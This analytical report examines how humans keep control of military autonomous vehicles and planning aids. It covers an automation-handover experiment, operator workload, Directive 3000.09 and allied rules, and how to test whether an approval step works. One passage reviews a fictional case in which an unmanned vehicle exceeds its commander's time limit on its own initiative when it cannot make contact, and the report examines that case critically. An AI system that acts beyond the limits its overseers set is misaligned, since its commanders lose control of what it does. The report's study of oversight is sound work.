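In an experiment, Vogl and colleagues compared automation that waits for consent with automation that takes over by itself. Twenty-four Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, did four jobs at once on a desktop computer. They responded to warning lights, set radio frequencies, kept a moving circle on a target and balanced fuel between tanks. Software estimated their workload from the tasks on the screen. It was set to automate a job when the estimate was too high and to give one back when it was too low.

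With voluntary handover, the software used a coloured switch to suggest the change, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handover, the software made the change and the aviator could neither refuse nor reverse it. In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds that triggered a change, and let aviators adjust some of the software's settings. Every aviator completed a ten-minute session with each type of handover, both with and without the panel.

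| | Forced, no panel | Voluntary, no panel | Forced, panel | Voluntary, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Comprehension, from 0 to 1** | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| **Prediction, from 0 to 1** | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| **Radio task score** | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| **Warning-light score** | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| **Multitasking efficiency** | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| **Reported workload, out of 100** | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

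Averaged over both displays, voluntary handover raised comprehension from 0.64 to 0.84 and the radio score from 44 to 69. Some of the gain in comprehension may have arisen because one question was about which jobs had recently been automated, and people probably remember a handover better if they made it themselves. Knowing which jobs were automated is still useful to someone who may have to take one back. With voluntary handover, aviators were slightly worse at reporting the immediate state of the screen, perhaps because deciding took some of their attention.

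While the fuel task was automated, aviators also spent less time watching it if they had handed it over voluntarily. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust. But watching less could also reflect complacency, because the automation was built to score only about 80% on that task and the aviators' answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly.

The results for the panel are much less clear. Vogl and colleagues conclude that it increased workload and made aviators worse at multitasking, watching the warning lights and predicting what would happen next. They recommend hiding such information by default during demanding phases of flight. But their published averages for those three abilities are higher with the panel, and reported workload barely changed. Comprehension was lower with the panel, which supports their advice, but the contradiction needs to be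 explained before designers rely on the other findings. The panel also explained why the software would take over a job, not why it recommended one plan over another, so the result has little bearing on displays that explain a recommendation.

Vogl and colleagues recommend that handover normally require the pilot's consent, with forced takeover only in emergencies such as an imminent collision. In a forced takeover, they recommend giving the pilot a clear reason and a quick way to resume control. The experiment supports consent as the normal rule, although its tasks involved no unmanned vehicles and no lost links. It did not test a veto, which might keep some of the benefits of consent without making the automation wait.

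### How many vehicles one operator can supervise

Claims like those by Thales and Aeronautics that one person can control several aircraft mean little without information on how often that person has to make a decision. Operators in the IMPACT experiment called about 24 plays an hour for a dozen simulated vehicles, or one play per vehicle every half hour. Four vehicles that each needed a decision every three minutes would require 80 decisions an hour, more than three times as many.

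The published experiments on unmanned teams offer little direct evidence on this question. Roth and Schulte varied the help that pilots received, but always gave them three aircraft. Their timings can still feed a rough calculation. Suppose each decision takes 17 seconds, about the average with a single proposed plan, and each vehicle needs one every three minutes on average. If requests arrive at random and the time per decision varies as in the simplest queueing model, the average wait before the operator starts on a request is:

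wait = t × b ÷ (1 − b)

where t is the average time per decision and b is the share of time the operator is busy.

| Vehicles | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | 38% | 10 seconds |
| **6** | 57% | 22 seconds |
| **8** | 76% | 53 seconds |
| **10** | 94% | nearly 5 minutes |

Doubling the team from four vehicles to eight makes the wait about five times as long, and with eleven or more the queue never stops growing. Eight vehicles would also keep the operator busy more than 70% of the time, the level at which earlier research found that performance can drop. The calculation leaves out every other duty, such as reading intelligence reports, so a real operator would reach these limits with fewer vehicles.

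Requests also tend to arrive together, because one event can disrupt several vehicles. If a storm forces new plans for twelve vehicles at once, an operator who needs 17 seconds for each will start on the last one after more than three minutes. Under a veto rule with a 30-second limit, the operator would finish checking only one plan, and the other eleven would start unchecked. Software could combine all twelve changes into one request about the storm, which would be much quicker to answer, but one hasty approval would then accept every mistake in the set.

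## Military rules, doctrine and testing for human control

Whether an operator must approve a plan depends largely on what the vehicles carry. American policy has detailed rules for software that helps select and attack targets, but far fewer for software that recommends where an unarmed aircraft should fly, as the planning aid does in the inlet mission.

### The American standard of human judgment

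The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association criticise it for this. A single level would be hard to set, because a ship's missile defences may have seconds to react while staff may plan an attack over several days. But without a definition, it is unclear how much an operator must know before approving a strike.

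The standard does not require a person to approve each attack. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person can assess the operational environment and decide to deploy a weapon that can then operate autonomously.

The directive is more specific about interfaces. They must be easy for trained operators to understand, make clear what the operator has to do and what the system will do, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Relevant personnel must also be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. A list of data sources could help an operator notice that orders from headquarters are not among them, but the directive does not require a display to show what is missing.

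The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment. They must also periodically review whether training teaches operators and commanders the system's limits under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. Testing must also be realistic, and the services must test again after changing the software. The directive lists faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure, so testers have good reason to examine the approval screen as well as the algorithm.

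### When software only recommends

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Its likely effect on three kinds of planning aid is as follows.

| What the planning aid does | Treatment under the 2023 text |
|---|---|
| **Recommends which unarmed vehicle should watch a boat** | Outside the directive |
| **Ranks targets for an armed aircraft, and the operator selects each one** | Semi-autonomous, if the aid is part of the weapon system. The rules on design, testing and training apply, but no senior review |
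| **Selects and attacks targets by itself once activated** | Autonomous. Senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding, with some exceptions, mainly for defensive systems |

The second and third rows differ in who selects the target. An operator may select a specific group, such as a particular flotilla, but a general type of vessel is too broad to count as the operator's selection. "Attack the three boats leaving the inlet" would qualify, while "attack any patrol boat you find" would not.

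Suppose the planning aid proposes those three boats as targets and the operator accepts after four seconds. The system can remain semi-autonomous only if the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets, but the directive sets no minimum time or amount of information for that decision. A program office could therefore argue that accepting the proposal is enough to avoid senior review, even if the operator had no real chance to assess it.

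Headquarters software that sends plans to several armed vehicles is harder to classify, because it contains no weapon and the directive leaves the definition of "weapon system" to a separate dictionary. A provision in the House version of the next defence bill would address such software directly. It would require the Pentagon to have guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force, including operational planning systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. An aid that only positions unarmed cameras might not be covered unless the pictures were meant to guide an attack.

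### Changes to the rules and the reviewers in 2026

President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Any version issued since then would replace the 2023 wording described above. The president's memorandum, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, asked for changes to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego warned the Pentagon against shortening tests or limiting commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

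The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, but by law it must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain why, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that emphasises human judgment and ultimate human responsibility. The bill also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

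The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats slow testing and certification as obstacles to fielding AI, and lets a new internal body waive non-statutory requirements. This could change who decides how much testing is enough. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems. The 2023 directive names its senior reviewers by office, so the new manager would not become one unless the Pentagon changed the text.

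The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could more directly change who is responsible for testing. Vincent reports that the Pentagon wants it to start initial operations by 1 October 2027 and is seeking "service-like authorities" for it. Under the 2023 directive, the military departments and Special Operations Command design and test autonomous weapons and train people to use them, while other combatant commands mainly have to use the weapons as tested and approved. If the new command took on both roles, the organisation most eager to field a system might also judge whether operators could control it. Special Operations Command already combines these roles, but the new arrangement would cover many more unmanned vehicles.

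### British and allied rules

The British Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers AI in general rather than weapons specifically. It puts into practice ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022. The principles call for "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" throughout a system's life and require that relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs.

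This wording would cover the planning aid in the inlet, even though its vehicles are unarmed. Someone would have to define how the operator controls the aid and what they need to understand about its advice. Those responsible for each system choose how to meet the principles, so a weak approval screen could still pass if nobody tested it with operators.

NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, also apply to military AI in general. They state that "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability" and call for "appropriate human-machine interaction". Hepworth and colleagues report that the United Nations group of experts on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The American, NATO and UN texts all rely on the word "appropriate", which makes agreement easier but leaves others to decide how much time, information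 and authority the human overseer should have.

### Extending mission command to machines

Many Western armed forces say they practise mission command, which lets subordinates decide how to carry out their orders. NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy. Hepworth and colleagues propose applying it to machines under the name "meaningful human command".

They contrast it with "meaningful human control", which they define as direct oversight of a system by a person who can intervene. Such control needs time and a working communications link, which an enemy can attack. It also gives up some of the speed that makes autonomous systems attractive. A commander who has set clear limits beforehand can let a machine act when nobody can supervise it.

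In one fictional example, a soldier needs surgery after an attack, but enemy air defences make a helicopter rescue too dangerous, so the commander uses an unmanned ground vehicle. The vehicle proposes three routes: a fast one across open ground, a partly covered track with a moderate risk of detection, and a steep, well-hidden route that is slow and could drain its battery. The commander picks the partly covered track and instructs the vehicle to prioritise concealment over speed. The vehicle must report if its exposure rises above the set limit, and it must notify the commander with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5% to the expected travel time.

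The vehicle repeats the mission and its main limits back to the commander, then sets off. Dust from the dry track makes the vehicle more visible, so it slows down, adding 2–3% to the journey time. Later a fallen tree blocks the way, and the only suitable detour would add 7%. On a 40-minute journey, the limit on added time would be two minutes, and the detour would add nearly three. The vehicle tries to report this to the commander, but the message fails. It takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when contact returns, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

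Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, meaning independent action that serves the commander's purpose. The example is a good argument for delegation because the soldier could have died if the vehicle had stopped at the tree until someone answered. A human driver would probably have taken the detour too.

But the order is ambiguous. It requires the vehicle to notify the commander, whereas in the story the vehicle needs permission to exceed the 5% limit. It's also unclear whether small delays add up. Two changes of 3% each would exceed 5% together but not separately. A human subordinate might ask about both points before leaving. The vehicle's read-back would help only if it stated how the vehicle interpreted the limit and what it would do if nobody answered.

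The fallen tree is also an easy case, because the vehicle can detect it. If headquarters had learned during the loss of contact that enemy troops had reached the detour, it could not have warned the vehicle, which would have carried the casualty towards them. The patrol boat in the inlet mission had the same problem when it lost its link.

### Trust, understanding and responsibility

Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of mission command for armed robots found that mutual trust does not apply to machines. A commander can have confidence in a vehicle that performs reliably, but the vehicle does not trust the commander. Hepworth and colleagues agree but argue that one-way confidence may be enough for a bounded task such as the evacuation. This is plausible because the commander mainly needs to know how the vehicle will behave. Trust also gives human subordinates the confidence to report bad news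 or question an order, and designers would have to build an equivalent into the vehicle's reporting rules.

Machine understanding is a more serious difficulty. Bunker gave a mixed verdict on whether machines can meet four other principles: shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four verdicts to yes, partly on the strength of their fictional evacuation. The vehicle succeeds because they wrote the necessary abilities into the story, so the example illustrates their proposal without testing it. They acknowledge that researchers have not yet defined or measured a machine's understanding in this setting.

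People may overestimate how well they understand an autonomous vehicle. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following a platoon sergeant because its software gives extra weight to familiar data. Soldiers might take this for loyalty and treat the vehicle like a military dog. They could then expect it to protect the sergeant when its software has no such goal.

Responsibility cannot pass to the vehicle. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, holds that a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and decides and leads. A machine can make some of the decisions, but it cannot answer to a court or a superior for the result. Both assessments rate risk acceptance as suitable for machines, but a machine can accept risk only in a narrow sense. The vehicle can calculate a risk and stay within a limit, while the commander accepts the risk by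 choosing that limit.

Hepworth and colleagues do not see this as an obstacle, because the human commander remains responsible and the unit already has rules for holding people to account. Their argument is strongest when the commander knew the machine's limits and had good evidence that it would respect them, and much weaker if the commander delegated an untested task. Mission command for machines is therefore reasonable for tasks that have measurable limits and depend on facts the vehicle can sense. The evidence does not yet support giving a machine a purpose in a sentence or two and expecting it to infer the unstated exceptions.

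### Who answers for accepted advice

An operator who accepts a recommendation has made a decision, even if software did nearly all the work. Directive 3000.09 requires people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons it covers to act with appropriate care and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles state that personnel remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI, so the fact that software recommended an action is not a sufficient defence.

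The operator who approves a plan is rarely the only person responsible for the result. Suppose the operator in the inlet mission accepts plan A, and the fishing boat's crew hear the aircraft and escape. If the operator had read the secrecy order and had time to check the plan, much of the fault is the operator's. If headquarters sent the order to the wrong desk, the operator could not have known about it. If a commander assigned the operator so many vehicles that there were only four seconds to check each plan, the commander shares the responsibility. The display's designers may share it too if they gave the plan a misleading label such as "risk: low".

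A rule that makes the operator responsible for every approved plan could make the system less safe. The people who choose the weights, the workload and the display would have less reason to fix problems with them if the operator always took the blame. If only the unit is held responsible, each person can blame someone else. Naming the person responsible for each of these choices before the mission would avoid much of the problem.

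### What the Pentagon's software documents require

Programme offices also have to turn these principles into requirements for the companies that build the software. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's standard process for buying software, helps them do this. They followed two hypothetical programmes through the planning stage and compared the documents each would have to produce.

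One programme was an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was a flight-planning optimiser that uses aircraft performance, weather and airspace restrictions to find fuel-efficient routes, which mission planners review. Lugo and Davis rated the official guidance as explicit, partial or absent on five concerns. For the targeting system, the results were:

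| Concern | Guidance | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing the AI** | Explicit | The detail is in supplementary guidance that a programme office could overlook |
| **Data and data rights** | Partial | No minimum standard for recording where training data came from or how well people labelled it |
| **Security and traceability** | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
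| **Updates and monitoring** | Partial | No clear trigger for retraining when performance declines |
| **Human oversight** | Partial | No standard decision point or criteria for checking it |

The guidance on human oversight covers accountability, limits on intended use and the ability to control the system. But the planning documents have no standard section for these requirements, and no review stops the programme if they are missing. One office might specify how long an operator has to reject a target and test whether that is enough time, while another might write only that a human will make the final decision. Both could fit the general guidance, but only the first gives contractors a specification they can build to and testers can measure against.

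Lugo and Davis found that existing guidance on data, testing and security was generally adequate for the flight-planning optimiser, which has no trained model and behaves predictably. The contrast with AI makes sense for the problems that AI adds, but it does not mean that an optimiser needs little oversight. Even if the aid in the inlet were an ordinary optimiser, it would still lack the secrecy order.

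The analysis is limited because one person made all the ratings, both programmes were hypothetical, and the documents dated from November 2025 or earlier. Parts of the process may have changed since then. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that new Pentagon guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026. The study is good evidence of a gap in the documents as they stood, but it did not measure how well real programmes handled oversight.

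### Is a required approval a safeguard or a formality?

The best argument for requiring approval is that it may be, as in the inlet, the last chance for anyone to notice that the plan conflicts with an order. People can often catch bad plans: participants in the Australian vehicle experiments rejected roughly seven in ten wrong ones. Approval also creates a definite point at which someone can stop a mission and a named person who has to justify letting it continue.

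Critics such as Anna Mysyshyn, who testified at the September 2026 hearing, reply that human approval can make a system look controlled when it isn't. Ineffective approval may be worse than none, because it can lead commanders to accept weaker testing and can shift blame to the operator. Under Directive 3000.09, a system can also be exempt from senior review if an operator selects its targets.

Hepworth and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that even a careful approval can arrive too late to be useful. This is a strong reason to set limits beforehand for urgent tasks, but it gives little reason to drop approval where the mission can wait a minute, as it could when the operator had to choose between the propeller aircraft and the quadcopter.

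An approval step can be a safeguard or a formality, and a test can show which it is at a particular control station. It is a safeguard if operators under a normal workload stop a substantial share of wrong plans without rejecting too many right ones, and a formality if the same wrong plans would go ahead with or without it.

### Making approval count

Ordinary mission records cannot show whether human oversight works. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* suggests measuring how often people override the software and how long they take to approve its advice. These figures are useful, but they don't show whether the decisions were right. If 20 of 1,000 plans are wrong, an operator who rejects only those 20 has an override rate of 2%, the same as an operator who accepts those 20 and rejects 20 correct plans.

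*Planted errors* solve this problem because the examiners know which plans are wrong. A simulated mission could include an order that reached the operator but not the planning aid, a route that ignores the wind forecast, and a target that moves after the operator approves the plan. It should also include unusual but correct plans, so that operators cannot pass by rejecting anything that looks odd. The errors should be rare and the workload realistic. Examiners should plant errors only in simulation, since an operator might accept one and send real vehicles on a bad mission.

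A short exercise provides little assurance that an operator will reliably catch wrong plans. An operator who catches only 75% of them has about a 6% chance of catching ten out of ten. To be 95% confident that an operator catches more than 90%, examiners would need to see 29 catches in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If one plan in 50 is wrong, the operator would have to review about 1,450 plans. At the pace of the IMPACT experiment, about 24 plays an hour, the test would take roughly 60 hours.

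Ten operators could split the work at six hours each, but the result would be a group average, which could hide one operator who misses most errors. A practical compromise would be to pool results when approving the control station, then use shorter exercises to find operators who need more training. The services should repeat the test after any update that changes the kinds of mistakes the aid makes, because operators may still be looking for the old ones.

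*Logs* should record enough to reconstruct the decision. For the inlet, that would include the plan and its alternatives, the data and software version behind them, when the plan appeared, which messages the operator had opened, the decision, and the orders each vehicle received. If the log shows that the secrecy order arrived at 10:02 and the operator opened it before accepting plan A at 10:04, investigators can focus on the operator's decision and the display. If the order never reached the control station, they should look at headquarters. The traceability gap that Lugo and Davis found matters here because nobody may be able to reproduce the recommendation without a record of the exact model and settings.

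*Authority to refuse* a plan must come from the commander as well as the software. Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for deactivating a system's functions, but a junior operator who can switch a system off may still not know whether they may reject a plan that a senior officer expects to succeed. Standing orders should let the operator refuse without first getting permission or proving the plan wrong. They should also state what the vehicles do next, such as hold position while the operator asks for another plan. If a superior then orders the original plan to go ahead, the log should record that decision under the superior's name.

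Exercises should test this authority too. An examiner could have a simulated commander press for quick approval just as a wrong plan appears. If the operator notices the error but accepts the plan anyway, the unit needs to change how it treats people who say no, rather than improve the display.
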